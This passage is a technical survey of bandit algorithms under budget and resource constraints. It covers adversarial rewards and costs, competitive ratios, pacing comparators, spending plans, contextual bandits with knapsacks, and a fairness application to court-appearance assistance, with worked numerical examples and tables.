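One experiment used ten advertisements, with up to three per round and a variance limit of 0.4. An algorithm that did not account for the limit exceeded it in almost every round. PASCombUCB met the safety requirement, but it took about 1.5 million rounds to confirm that the best safe set was safe. Until then it mostly had to post smaller sets, which earned less. The guarantee covers only the variances of the chosen sets, so a set that meets the limit can still earn little in a given round.

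## Budgets when rewards and costs are chosen by an adversary

Most of the guarantees so far rely on each arm keeping the same distribution, so that early results can be used to estimate what the rest of the budget can earn. If rewards and costs can change arbitrarily, early results provide no information about later rounds. No algorithm can then guarantee that its regret under a total budget grows more slowly than T. Researchers have instead aimed for a fraction of the comparator's reward or restricted when the comparator may spend.

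### Spend or save

Immorlica and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two arms and a budget of T/2, or 5,000 units when T = 10,000. Arm 1 is the null arm. Arm 2 uses one unit of the budget per play and earns 1/2 per play in the first half of the run. In the second half, it earns either 1 in every round or 0 in every round.

The comparator is the fixed mixed policy that earns the most on the actual sequence, playing until the rounds or the budget run out. If arm 2 earns nothing in the second half, this policy plays arm 2 in every round until the budget runs out at the halfway point, earning 2,500. If arm 2 earns 1 per play in the second half, the best fixed policy plays it half the time, earning 1,250 in the first half and 2,500 in the second.

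The learner sees the same data in both cases during the first half, so it spends the same amount on average, say s units. If later plays earn nothing, its average total reward is s/2. If they earn 1 each, it should spend the rest of its budget, for an average total of s/2 + (5,000 − s) = 5,000 − s/2.

| Units spent in the first half | Reward if later plays earn 0 | Regret | Reward if later plays earn 1 | Regret | Worse ratio |
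|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,500 | 5,000 | −1,250 | unlimited |
| 2,500 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 3,750 | 0 | 2 |
| 3,750 | 1,875 | 625 | 3,125 | 625 | 1.33 |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 750 | 1.25 |
| 5,000 | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 | 1,250 | 1.5 |

The last column gives the competitive ratio, the comparator's reward divided by the learner's. Spending more in the first half lowers the ratio in one case and raises it in the other, so the best choice makes the two ratios equal. Solving 2,500/(s/2) = 3,750/(5,000 − s/2) gives s = 4,000, or 0.4T, and a ratio of 5/4.

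The two regrets are 2,500 − s/2 and s/2 − 1,250. They add up to 1,250 whatever s is, so at least one is 625 or more. For general T, every plan has regret of at least T/16 in one of the two cases, so a longer run doesn't reduce the average loss per round.

Immorlica and colleagues point out that the example works even if the learner sees every arm's reward and cost in each round before it chooses, so the difficulty does not come from the need to explore.

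A comparator that could switch arms at any time would earn 5,000 in the second case by saving its whole budget. Immorlica and colleagues consider such a comparator too strong. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds and a budget of 10, and an arm earns 1 per round during one unknown block of ten rounds and nothing otherwise. Someone who knows the block earns 10. The learner can test at most 10 of the 1,000 blocks, so it finds the right one at most 1 percent of the time and earns at most 0.1 on average. The ratio of the comparator's earnings to the learner's is therefore at least 100, which is T/B².

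The best single arm is an uninteresting comparator because, with K arms, no learner can guarantee a ratio better than about K against it. Picking one arm at random and playing it throughout already achieves K in expectation.

### Ratios that grow with log T

A learner with a small budget may have to decide repeatedly whether to spend or save. Immorlica and colleagues divide the run into T/B phases of B rounds each. Playing arm 2 still uses 1 unit of budget, but it earns B/T in phase 1, 2B/T in phase 2 and so on, up to 1 in the last phase. After some phase, the rewards drop to zero permanently and without warning. The learner has to spend some of its budget now in case the rewards are about to stop, and save some in case they keep rising.

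If the rewards stop after phase τ, the comparator plays arm 2 with probability 1/τ in each round and earns B²(τ + 1)/(2T). The learner's best plan gives the same ratio wherever the rewards stop, which requires spending 1/(2j) times as much in each later phase j as in phase 1. Let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + B/T, with one term for each phase. The learner then uses the whole budget by spending 2B/(1 + H) in phase 1, and the ratio is (1 + H)/2.

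| Phases (T/B) | Share of the budget spent in phase 1 | Best possible ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.25 |
| 10 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 32% | 3.1 |
| 1,000 | 24% | 4.2 |

The first row is the spend-or-save example. With 10,000 rounds and a budget of 100, there are 100 phases, and the learner has to spend 32 units in phase 1, when each play earns only 0.01. If the rewards continue to the end, the learner earns about 16 and the comparator about 50. Since H grows like the logarithm of T/B, the ratio grows with log T when the budget B is much smaller than T.

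Immorlica and colleagues also give an algorithm whose ratio grows no faster than log T. It runs LagrangeBwK with a different maximum price, based on a guess G of the comparator's total reward. With one resource, the price is simply fixed at G/(2B), half of what the comparator earns per unit of budget. Suppose the guess is right. Apart from the arm player's regret, there are two possibilities:

- If the budget runs out, the learner has paid B × G/(2B) = G/2 in charges. Its rewards must be at least that high, because otherwise the null arm would have done better.
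- If the budget doesn't run out, the learner has done at least as well as the comparator's policy would have done at this price. That policy earns G and pays at most G/2, so the learner earns at least G/2.

Either way, the learner earns at least half of the comparator's reward. By the same argument, with m resources the learner earns at least 1/(m + 1) of the comparator's reward.

The logarithm arises because the algorithm has to guess G. It draws its guess at random between √T and T on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 100 and 200 is as likely as one between 5,000 and 10,000. If the guess is too low, the learner spends its budget on poor rewards. If the guess is more than about twice the true value, the price may be so high that the learner plays only the null arm.

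Averaged over all guesses, the ratio is at most (m + 1)/2 × ln T, apart from lower-order terms. For one resource and 10,000 rounds, this is about 9. The guarantee is useful only if the budget and the comparator's reward are both well above √(KT). A more complicated version updates the guess during the run and achieves a ratio of order m·log T with high probability, not just on average.

In *Online Learning with Vector Costs and Bandits with Knapsacks*, Kesselheim and Singla (2020) reduced the factor m to log m. For 100 resources, the factor falls from 100 to about 5, ignoring constants. They also showed that a ratio of order log m·log T is the best possible in general.

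### A constant ratio for large budgets

If the budget is a fixed share of T, the number of phases in the example above is fixed too, so the lower bound no longer grows with T. Immorlica and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could achieve a constant ratio in this case. Celli, Castiglioni and Kroer (2023) proved in *Best of Many Worlds Guarantees for Online Learning with Knapsacks* that one can. Their ratio is the largest possible cost of a play divided by α, so it is 1/α if a play costs at most 1.

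A policy that copies the comparator with probability α and otherwise plays the null arm shows why 1/α is plausible. Its expected cost is at most α in every round, however much the comparator spends, and its expected reward is α times the comparator's. A learner that does as well as this policy therefore has a ratio of at most 1/α.

For α = 0.2, the guaranteed ratio is 5, while the example with phases shows only that no learner can do better than 1.64. For α = 0.01, the guaranteed ratio is 100, much worse than the 9 that Immorlica and colleagues' algorithm achieves over 10,000 rounds by guessing.

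Celli and colleagues use two players, as in LagrangeBwK, but they cap the Lagrange multiplier at 1/α and don't need a guess. The same algorithm has regret of order √T if the arms' distributions don't change. It doesn't need to be told which kind of environment it is in, which answers another question that Immorlica and colleagues left open.

### Soft limits and changing costs

Under a soft limit, play continues to the last round, so the comparator can no longer spend its budget in the first half and stop. This makes the spend-or-save example easy. Arm 2 always costs 1, so a fixed policy can play it only half the time, and that policy earns 1,250 if the later rewards are zero. A learner that also plays arm 2 half the time has no regret in either case.

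The problem returns if costs can also change. Suppose the limit is 0.2 per round on average, which allows a total of 2,000, and arm 2 costs 0.4 and earns 1/2 in each round of the first half. In the second half, it either still costs 0.4 and earns 1, or becomes free and earns nothing. If it becomes free, a policy that always plays arm 2 costs exactly 2,000 in total and earns 2,500. If it still costs 0.4, the best fixed policy plays it half the time and earns 3,750.

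The two targets are the same as before. The budget also covers 5,000 plays at a cost of 0.4 each, so the learner's regret is again at least 625 in one of the two cases unless it overspends. Each unit of overspending allows only 2.5 more plays, so the learner would have to overspend by an amount proportional to T to bring regret below order T in both cases.

Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009) proved in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints* that no learner can, in general, attain the reward-in-hindsight, which they defined as the most the learner could have earned within its average limits if it had known the environment's choices in advance.

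A learner can attain the convex hull of the reward-in-hindsight, which is the largest convex function that never exceeds the reward-in-hindsight. Both are functions of how often the environment makes each choice. Mannor and colleagues showed that no learner can attain more when there is a single constraint.

In the example, the convex hull gives an attainable target of 1,250 if arm 2 becomes free and 3,750 if it doesn't. A learner that plays arm 2 half the time throughout earns exactly these amounts. The target is lower in the first case because it excludes using later free rounds to offset earlier overspending.

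A learner can still guarantee a fraction of the original target if there is slack, meaning that some cautious policy stays at least ρ below every limit in every round, and if no policy ever exceeds a limit by more than 1. In a 2026 paper on changing constraints, Stradi and colleagues explain the guarantee using a mixture that gives weight ρ/(1 + ρ) to the comparator's policy and the rest to the cautious one. The comparator's policy adds at most ρ/(1 + ρ) to the excess in any round, and the cautious policy subtracts at least as much. The mixture therefore meets every limit in every round and earns at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the comparator's reward.

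Bernasconi and colleagues' primal-dual method uses players that have low regret on every interval. It achieves this fraction with regret and signed violation of order √T. For ρ = 0.2, the fraction is one sixth, slightly less than the one fifth that Celli and colleagues guarantee for a budget with α = 0.2. The fractions differ because a cost between 0 and 1 can exceed a limit of 0.2 by at most 0.8, not by 1.

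*Online Resource Allocation With General Constraints* (Chiefari, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) combines hard budgets with soft limits. For example, an advertiser may have a fixed sum to spend and also want a minimum return on it. The paper's algorithm never exceeds the budgets and keeps the signed violation of the soft limits to about √T. Its reward is at least ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best possible reward, minus a term of order √T.

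The algorithm doesn't need to know ρ, and the comparator may choose a different action in every round, but the learner sees each round's rewards and costs before it acts. The difficult part of the proof is handling actions that break the return requirement while saving a lot of money, because satisfying one constraint by a wide margin can hide the violation of another. Chiefari and colleagues show that the prices eventually make such actions unprofitable.

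### Holding the comparator to a pace

In both hard examples, the comparator gains by overspending early and making up for it later. A comparator that must stay within α in every round can't do this. In the spend-or-save example, this restricted comparator can play arm 2 only half the time, so it earns 1,250 or 3,750. A learner that also plays arm 2 half the time has no regret against it.

The prices in a primal-dual algorithm show why this works in general. Over the whole run, the comparator's policy would pay a net charge of

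Σ λ_t (c_t − α),

where λ_t is the price in round t and c_t is the policy's expected cost in that round. If c_t is at most α in every round, no term is positive, so the policy never pays a net charge, whatever the prices are. An arm player with low regret must then earn about as much as the comparator, apart from any refunds and charges of its own, which the price player's low regret keeps under control.

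If the comparator meets the limit in total but not in every round, its charges and refunds cancel only when the price is constant. Suppose the price in the spend-or-save example is 0.5 in the first half and zero in the second. A policy that spends its whole budget in the first half is charged 0.5 × 0.5 × 5,000 = 1,250 and gets no refund later. An arm player can therefore earn 1,250 less than this policy and still have no regret in the game.

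Adversarial rewards are easier to handle under a per-round policy limit, as in Genalti and colleagues' work, because saving in one round doesn't let the learner spend more in another. The learner therefore never has to decide how much to save.

*Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) likewise describes the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues as applying to comparators that satisfy the constraints only on average over the whole run. Much of the later research on soft limits requires the comparator to satisfy the constraints in every round, but the learner only in total. *Online Learning under Adversarial Nonlinear Constraints* (2023) calls this difference a "major asymmetry" in how researchers measure regret.

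*A New Benchmark for Online Learning with Budget-Balancing Constraints* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Sinha and Vaze (2024) achieved regret of order √T and positive violation of order √T·log T with such a comparator. In Sinha and Vaze's setting, the learner can choose any point in a convex set and sees the whole loss and constraint functions after each round.

Low regret against a weaker comparator doesn't mean a higher reward. If the later rewards are zero, the learner that plays arm 2 half the time has no regret against the paced comparator but earns only half of the possible 2,500. The learner that spends 4,000 units in the first half earns 2,000 in that case. If the later rewards are 1, it earns 3,000, while the learner that plays arm 2 half the time earns 3,750. A paced comparator is a sensible target only where steady spending is a reasonable goal.

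### Short windows

Requiring the comparator to keep to α in every round rules out many harmless strategies, such as alternating between spending 1 and 0. A looser rule lets the comparator spend at most αw in any w consecutive rounds. For soft limits, Liakopoulos and colleagues (2019) achieve regret and violation of order w^(1/3)·T^(2/3) against such a comparator. For a hard budget on one resource, Braverman and colleagues obtain regret of order √T + √(wT), ignoring logarithms and the number of arms. For T = 10,000 and w = 100, that is about 1,100.

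Braverman and colleagues also study a comparator that may choose a new mixed policy in each of T/w separate windows, as long as it spends at most αw in each. The regret is then of order

T/√w + √(wT).

Provably, no algorithm can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term arises because the best policy may change with every window. Relearning it adds about √w per window, for a total of about T/√w. The second term comes from having to decide within each window whether to spend the budget or save it. For 10,000 rounds, the formula gives about 2,000 with windows of 100 rounds, and about 3,500 with windows of either 10 or 1,000. With a single window of 10,000 rounds, it gives no guarantee.

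To prove that the second term is unavoidable, Braverman and colleagues let the rewards follow a random walk. In each window, one arm gives rewards in the first half and another in the second, and each new reward is slightly higher or lower than the last with equal probability. A unit of budget therefore brings the same expected reward now or later, so no spending plan beats any other in expectation. The comparator is chosen with knowledge of which half of each window has higher rewards, and it spends everything there.

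### Measuring how uneven the spending is

Windows are one way to limit how unevenly the comparator spends, but a strategy may be close to an even pace without fitting them exactly. Braverman and colleagues' main result uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much budget one would have to move, and over how many rounds, to turn one spending pattern into another. Moving one unit by ten rounds adds 10 to the distance, as does moving ten units by one round. For two patterns c and d with the same total, the distance is

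Σ_t |(c_1 + … + c_t) − (d_1 + … + d_t)|.

In the spend-or-save example, the comparator that spends everything in the first half has to move 2,500 units of spending by an average of 5,000 rounds to reach an even pace. The total distance is 2,500 × 5,000 = 12.5 million, or T²/8.

Braverman and colleagues' algorithm, LagrangianEMD, has regret of order √(KT·ln F) + √E against the best of F given strategies, each within a distance E of spending at most α per round. The algorithm adjusts its penalty per unit of spending by gradient descent with step size η. Moving one unit of spending by one round therefore changes the penalty for it by at most η, and each strategy's net penalty over the run is at most ηE. A smaller step lowers this bound but makes the penalty adjust more slowly. A step of order 1/√E balances these effects if E is larger than T.

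The result assumes that no arm's reward exceeds a fixed multiple of its cost, and the regret grows in proportion to that multiple. This assumption limits how much reward the learner can miss after its budget runs out.

In *Optimally Pacing Budget Spending and Learning*, Braverman, Liu and colleagues (2026) later replaced this distance with a simpler measure, the maximum cumulative deviation D. This is the furthest that the comparator's total spending ever gets ahead of or behind schedule. The table compares the two measures for 10,000 rounds and a budget of 5,000. The third column gives the earth mover's term in the regret bound, without constants.

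| Comparator's spending per round | Earth mover's distance E | √E | Maximum deviation D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 in every round | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 in alternate rounds | 2,500 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 1 for 100 rounds, then 0 for 100, repeatedly | 250,000 | 500 | 50 |
| 1 in the first half, 0 in the second | 12.5 million | about 3,500 | 2,500 |

The new regret bound is of order (√T + D)·√(ln F). Ignoring the factor √(ln F), the D term is never much larger than √E. Spending can't change by more than 1 per round, so a deviation of D takes at least D rounds to build up and about as many to disappear, and E is therefore at least about D². If the same deviation builds up and disappears repeatedly, E grows while D stays the same.

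Braverman and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, so D determines how fast regret must grow. In the spend-or-save example, D is T/4, so regret proportional to T is unavoidable.

These results assume that the learner sees, after each round, what every arm would have earned and cost. With ordinary bandit feedback, the 2025 bound still applies, but the newer one doesn't. The main theorem also treats a mixed policy as if it earned exactly its average reward and incurred exactly its average cost. Drawing arms at random from that policy instead adds regret of order √T.

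The gain is larger if the learner sees the current round's rewards and costs before choosing, because the √T term disappears. Suppose red and blue balls arrive alternately, each with a visible value. The learner may take half of the balls in total, including fractions of balls, and its regret is measured against taking all the red balls or all the blue ones. The earlier bound gives regret of order √T, or about 100 for 10,000 balls, while the new algorithm's regret stays below a constant however many balls arrive.

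The usual primal-dual method penalizes spending that deviates from an even pace, but measures regret against the red or the blue strategy. The new algorithm instead measures both its reward and its spending against the same mixture of the two strategies. In each round, it chooses how much of the ball to take by solving a small problem that guards against the worst mixture and price. If it took exactly what that mixture would take, neither its regret nor its excess spending relative to the mixture would grow.

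All these conditions on pace apply to the comparator, so a learner can spend much faster than the comparator and still have low regret if it has also earned much more. Braverman and colleagues therefore offer a version that plays the null arm whenever its spending gets too far ahead of schedule. This keeps the learner's own deviation from the schedule to order D, which is close to a running budget with a limited overdraft.

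### Spending plans

Spending a budget evenly over time may be the wrong schedule. Advertising platforms such as Meta and Google predict how traffic will vary and suggest how much of an advertiser's budget to spend at each time. *No-Regret Learning Under Adversarial Resource Constraints* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive such a spending plan. The comparator's expected cost in every round must stay within the plan's amount for that round, but the learner may depart from the plan as long as it stays within the total budget.

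Over T rounds, the regret is of order √T divided by the smallest per-round budget in the plan. With 10,000 rounds and a plan that never budgets less than 0.2 per round, that is about 500. This bound becomes useless if some rounds have a budget near zero, but a modified version of the algorithm then has regret of order T^(3/4), or about 1,000.

A plan for the spend-or-save example might allow 0.8 per round in the first half and 0.2 in the second. Under this plan, a comparator that can change its policy between rounds earns 2,000 or 3,000, the same as the learner with the best competitive ratio. Whoever writes the plan has to choose between spending and saving in advance, and if they guess badly, a learner can have low regret and still earn little.

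Stradi and colleagues let the comparator change its policy if the learner sees rewards and costs before acting, but use a fixed mixed policy as the comparator if the learner sees them only afterwards. Since arm 2 always costs 1, a fixed policy that meets the plan above can play it at most 20 percent of the time, even in the first half. An uneven plan helps a fixed policy only if the arms' costs vary with the plan.

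Stradi and colleagues also consider comparators that slightly exceed the spending plan, but the regret then grows with the sum of the excesses. If a comparator alternates between spending 1 and 0 while the plan allows 0.5 per round, its excesses add up to 2,500 over 10,000 rounds, even though it is never more than 0.5 ahead of schedule. Braverman and colleagues' maximum deviation handles this case much better.

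### Costs that change only a little

If each arm's mean cost never changes, a fixed mixed policy that meets a soft limit in total also meets it in every round. Regret of order √T against such a policy is then possible, even if an adversary chooses the rewards. Stradi and colleagues (2026) show how this guarantee weakens as the costs become less stable.

The corruption C measures how unstable the mean costs are. For each constraint, every arm is assigned a fixed cost, and the distances between the arms' actual mean costs and these fixed costs are added up over all arms and rounds. The fixed costs are chosen to make this total as small as possible, and C is the largest total for any constraint. It is zero if the means never change, and it can grow in proportion to T if they change freely. If one arm's mean cost shifts by 1 for 50 rounds and all mean costs are otherwise constant, C is 50. In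 the example where arm 2 costs 0.4 and then becomes free, C is 2,000.

If the learner sees every arm's cost after each round, its regret and positive violation are both of order √T + C. For 10,000 rounds and C = 50, that is about 150, ignoring constants and logarithms. The ρ/(1 + ρ) guarantee would allow the learner to lose most of the comparator's reward even in this mild case, and it covers only signed violation.

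The learner's task is harder when it sees only the cost of the arm it played. A few misleading observations can make a good arm's cost look too high, and if the learner then avoids that arm, it gets no data to correct the mistake. Stradi and colleagues therefore have the learner play arms uniformly at random for the first n rounds. After that, it uses only policies that meet the limits under optimistic cost estimates.

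With n rounds of exploration, for any n of at least √T, the regret is of order n + CT/n and the positive violation is of order n + C. If C = 50 and T = 10,000, exploring for 100 rounds gives a regret bound of about 5,100 and a violation bound of about 150. Exploring for 700 rounds lowers the regret bound to about 1,400 but raises the violation bound to about 750, because the algorithm plays randomly in the early rounds, regardless of the limit.

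## Budgets shared across different cases

In a contextual bandit problem, the learner sees a description of each case, called the context, before it picks an arm. For a doctor choosing a treatment, the context might be the patient's age and test results. In other problems, it could be a customer's past purchases or a prompt to a language model. The same arm can have different rewards and costs in different cases, but one budget covers them all, so the learner has to decide which cases to spend it on.

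### The best policy for a mixed population

A policy is now a rule that gives the probability of each arm in every context. Let x(a|z) be the probability of arm a in context z, and let r(z, a) and c_i(z, a) be the arm's mean reward and mean use of resource i in that context. The linear program for the best play becomes:

- maximize E[Σ x(a|z) r(z, a)]
- subject to E[Σ x(a|z) c_i(z, a)] ≤ α for each of the m resources.

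Here E averages over contexts, weighted by how common they are. The program limits the average cost over the population, but not the cost within any one context.

Suppose half of 10,000 patients are younger and half are older. As before, the mild drug cures half the patients and injures nobody, while the harsh drug cures everyone. The harsh drug now injures only a quarter of younger patients but still injures all older ones. With α = 0.2, the budget is 2,000 injuries, and the best policy allocates it as follows.

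| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cures per injury | 2 | 0.5 |
| Patients given the harsh drug | 5,000 | 750 |
| Injuries | 1,250 | 750 |

The policy gives the harsh drug to younger patients first because the drug produces four times as many extra cures per injury in them as in older patients. The rest of the budget goes to older patients. In total, the policy cures 7,875 people. A learner that ignored age could give the drug to 32 percent of patients and would cure 6,600.

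*Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015) shows that, as in the problem without contexts, no adaptive strategy that stays within the budget can beat this program.

The learner needs only one price per resource, however many kinds of patient there are, though it still has to learn what each arm does in each context. At a price of 0.5 per injury, the harsh drug scores 1 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.875 for a younger patient and 0.5 for an older one, while the mild drug scores 0.5 for both. Younger patients therefore get the harsh drug, and the two drugs tie for older patients.

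### Choosing from a list of policies

Twenty yes-or-no questions about each patient produce about a million possible contexts, so a trial with 10,000 patients would never encounter most of them. The designer can instead supply a list of policies, such as "give the harsh drug to everyone under 60", and compare the learner with the best mix of them. Badanidiyuru, Langford and Slivkins studied this problem in 2014. Their algorithm has nearly the best possible regret, but they left open how to compute its choices efficiently, and the learner has to know how common each context is.

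*An efficient algorithm for contextual bandits with knapsacks* (Agrawal, Devanur and Li, 2015) removed both limitations. Its algorithm can evaluate policies it has not followed. If it gives a patient the harsh drug with probability 0.2 and the patient recovers, it records a reward of 5 for the harsh drug and 0 for the mild one. These records are very noisy but correct on average.

The algorithm scores each policy by its estimated reward minus a penalty for exceeding a slightly reduced budget. It then looks for a mix of policies that scores well and still tries every arm often enough. It avoids checking every policy by using an optimization routine that finds the best policy for any given set of data.

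With F policies on the list, the regret is at most of order

(OPT/B + 1)·√(KT·ln F),

up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the total reward of the best mix. Going from a thousand policies to a million raises this bound by only about 40 percent. The weak point is the optimization routine. Agrawal and Devanur prove that its task is NP-hard even for simple policies that pick the arm with the highest weighted sum of features, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it.

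### A linear model of rewards and costs

Agrawal and Devanur avoid the list by using a linear model, in which an arm's mean reward and mean costs are weighted sums of its d features. The weights are unknown but stay the same in every round, while the features can change.

The weights that fit the data so far form an ellipsoid around the least-squares estimate, narrow in directions where the learner has plenty of data and wide elsewhere. Suppose there are two features, and the learner has seen 99 cases with only the first. Its uncertainty about another such case is about a tenth of what it was at the start. Its uncertainty about a case with only the second feature has not shrunk. For a case with both features, its uncertainty is about 70 percent of the starting value.

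The algorithm also needs a cap Z on the sum of the prices. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Observe every arm's features.
2. For each arm, find the highest mean reward and the lowest total charge for resources that are consistent with the ellipsoids.
3. Play the arm with the highest value of reward minus charge.
4. Observe the actual reward and costs. Stop if a resource has run out, and otherwise update the estimates.
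5. Adjust the prices as Hedge does, keeping their sum at or below Z.

The cap Z should be at least OPT/B, because an extra unit of budget can raise the best total reward by as much as that. If the cap is lower, overspending might gain more reward than the price takes away, while a much higher cap lets the prices vary more and increases the regret. In the trial above, OPT/B is about 3.9, although the right price is only 0.5.

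The method needs a large budget because the learner has to estimate OPT to set Z. The learner spends the first T₀ rounds playing whichever arm has the most uncertain features, then scales up the results to the whole run. The error in its estimate of OPT is about dT/√T₀, up to logarithms. Z is this estimate divided by B, so the error has to be smaller than B for the cap to be useful.

More exploration would reduce the error, but each exploratory round can use a unit of budget worth OPT/B. To keep that loss comparable to the rest of the regret, Agrawal and Devanur explore for only √T rounds, which leaves an error of about dT^(3/4). They therefore require B to be above dT^(3/4), and then get regret of order (OPT/B + 1)·d√T, regardless of the number of arms. With five features and 10,000 rounds, the required budget is 5,000, or half a unit per round. With a million rounds, the required budget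 per round falls to about 0.16 units.

### Using any prediction method

A linear model can't represent a drug that is dangerous only for older patients with kidney disease, unless the designer adds a feature for that combination. Two groups of researchers independently found ways to use more flexible prediction methods, such as neural networks. *Optimal Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks under Realizability via Regression Oracles* (Han, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) uses one method to predict each arm's reward and another to predict its costs. The learner again uses prices to combine the predictions into a score.

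General prediction methods don't come with confidence ellipsoids, so the learner explores by randomizing. It plays each arm other than the apparent best with probability

1/(K + γ × gap),

where the gap is the difference between the two arms' scores and γ controls how much the learner explores. With two arms and γ = 100, the worse arm gets a probability of a third if the gap is 0.01, but only 2 percent if the gap is 0.5.

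If the total squared prediction error is U, the regret is at most of order (T/B + 1)·√(KTU), up to logarithmic terms. For linear functions and one resource, U is about d·log T. If the budget is also a fixed share of T, the bound grows like √(dKT), compared with d√T for the ellipsoid method. With 100 features, the ellipsoid method's factor d is 100, while √(dK) is about 22 for five arms and 316 for 1,000 arms, so the new bound is better in the first case and worse in the second.

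Han and colleagues also show that a simple reward model doesn't help much if costs are hard to predict. They construct problems in which both ordinary arms earn the same reward, so the learner can lose reward only by using too much of the budget.

Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023) get similar results in *Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* by using such a method as the arm player in LagrangeBwK. Their version also handles minimum requirements and negative resource consumption. It keeps regret and constraint violations to order √T if the budget is a fixed share of T and the learner knows a fixed positive amount of slack.

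Lin, Yang and Mo (2026), in *Action-Centered Causal Bandits for Budget-Constrained Promotion Targeting*, estimate only how much better each arm is than doing nothing. In their example, a $100 credit raises the success rate by 3 percentage points among a website's most active job posters and by 15 points among moderately active ones. If there is money for only a fifth of users, the credits should go to the moderately active posters, even if the most active ones succeed more often overall.

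To isolate this difference, the learner uses its own choice probabilities. If it offers the credit with probability 0.2, it can weight the outcomes of users who get the credit by 0.8 and those of other users by −0.2. Whatever a user would have done anyway then contributes 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0 on average. In a test with real user features and simulated outcomes, this approach had a regret of 498, compared with 620 for the best method that predicted total rewards. But the version that did best chose its arms by a rule the √T guarantee doesn't cover.

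### When the order of cases is unpredictable

All these guarantees assume that contexts always come from the same distribution. Slivkins and colleagues show that changing contexts alone can bring back the spend-or-save problem. In their example, the first half of the run has only medium-value cases, and the second half has either only high-value cases or only low-value ones.

*A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (Sarkar and Sinha, 2026) allows contexts to arrive in any order but uses a weaker comparator, which may play an arm only if its cost in that case is certain to be within the limit. Regret and overspending are then both of order √(TU), ignoring the number of arms. With T = 10,000 and U = 10, √(TU) is about 320, compared with about 1,800 for earlier bounds of order T^(3/4)·U^(1/4), which assumed random contexts. But in the trial above,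 this comparator could use only the mild drug and would cure 5,000 patients, compared with the 7,875 possible under the total budget.

### Budgets close to √T

The first contextual methods that worked with budgets near √T needed a finite set of policies or contexts. Agrawal and colleagues' algorithm works with budgets above about √(KT·ln F) because it has a finite list of policies. *Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks for a Conversion Model* (Li and Stoltz, 2022) handles similar budgets with a finite set of contexts. In its application, a bank offers discounts on loans, and a discount costs money only if the customer accepts. In every round, the learner solves the linear program with optimistic estimates of the acceptance rates and a slightly reduced budget.

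With finitely many contexts, the learner can do even better if it knows exactly what each arm costs. The algorithm in *Reoptimization Algorithms for Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Xu, 2026) solves the program again in every round, using the budget left per remaining round. For example, a learner that has spent 1,100 of its 2,000 units halfway through 10,000 rounds plans for 0.18 units per round from then on. The total regret is of order (ln T)³. Ignoring constants, this is smaller than √T only in runs of more than about 24 million rounds.

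*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) handles budgets near √T without a finite list of contexts or policies. Its method uses a price that starts at zero and changes by gradient descent with step size η, so the overspending is about the final price divided by η. Suppose there are 10,000 rounds, the budget is 500, and an extra unit of budget is worth up to 20 in reward. With η = 1/√T = 0.01, the learner may overspend by 20/0.01 = 2,000 units, which no safety margin can cover because it is four times the whole budget.

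In general, the right price can be as high as 1/α, so with this step size the overspending can reach √T/α. This bound is smaller than the budget αT only if α is above T^(−1/4), which again means a budget above T^(3/4). A step size of 0.2 would reduce the overspending in the example to 100 units, but the learner doesn't know the right price in advance.

Chzhen and colleagues' learner finds a suitable step size η by doubling, starting from 1/√T. Whenever its overspending exceeds a set threshold of order √T, it resets the price to zero and doubles η. Once η is large enough for the right price, overspending almost certainly never exceeds the threshold again. There are only a few restarts, so a margin of order √T, up to logarithms, covers the overspending from all of them.

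With high probability, the learner stays within its total budget and has regret of order (1 + λ*)·√T, up to logarithmic factors, where λ* is the optimal dual variable for the reduced budget. In the trial above, λ* is about 0.5, so this bound is better than one that grows with OPT/B. But the constants are so large that, with one constraint and 95 percent confidence, the margin leaves no usable budget in runs shorter than about 300 million rounds.

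Even with better constants, random variation makes such small budgets hard to meet. Suppose a cost is equally likely to be 1 or −1 in every round, as when a constraint compares spending on two groups. Over 10,000 rounds, the total has a standard deviation of 100. A learner that repeats a single policy has to aim for a total about 165 below the limit to meet it 95 percent of the time. That margin is 8 percent of a budget of 2,000, but more than 80 percent of a budget of 200.

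If costs can't be negative, a small total varies less. If each of 10,000 patients has an independent 1 percent chance of injury, the standard deviation of the number of injuries is only about 10. Chzhen and colleagues expect much lower regret to be possible in such problems if the null arm is available.

### Sharing help between two groups

Chzhen and colleagues wanted small budgets because they were interested in fairness. They require each group's average spending per person to be within a tolerance τ of the overall average. Each group adds two constraints, one against getting too much and one against getting too little. If τ is near 1/√T, these constraints have budgets near √T.

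Their simulation, based on earlier work by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, concerns people who have to appear in court. The learner can offer a ride to 5 percent of them and a transit voucher to 20 percent, and it tries to maximize attendance. The people belong to two groups of about equal size, and help has a larger effect in one. Without a fairness constraint, all the help would go to that group. The table shows averages over 100 runs with 5,000 people each, using the step size that gave the highest attendance.

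| | Nearly equal help (τ = 10⁻⁷) | Some difference allowed (τ = 0.025) |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible attendance | 46.9% | 47.3% |
| Learner's attendance | 45.9% | 46.3% |
| Difference between groups in number of people helped (average for rides and vouchers) | 2 | 112 |

Requiring nearly equal help lowered attendance by about 20 people out of 5,000. Giving out the same number of rides and vouchers at random would have left the groups differing by about 19 on average. The learner came closer to equality than that because its penalty for helping a group rises when that group gets ahead.

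A learner that started with the right prices but never changed them did badly. It gave vouchers to only 13 percent of people, and the groups differed by about 250. At the right prices, many choices are nearly tied, so small errors in the estimated rewards can shift a lot of help from one group to the other.

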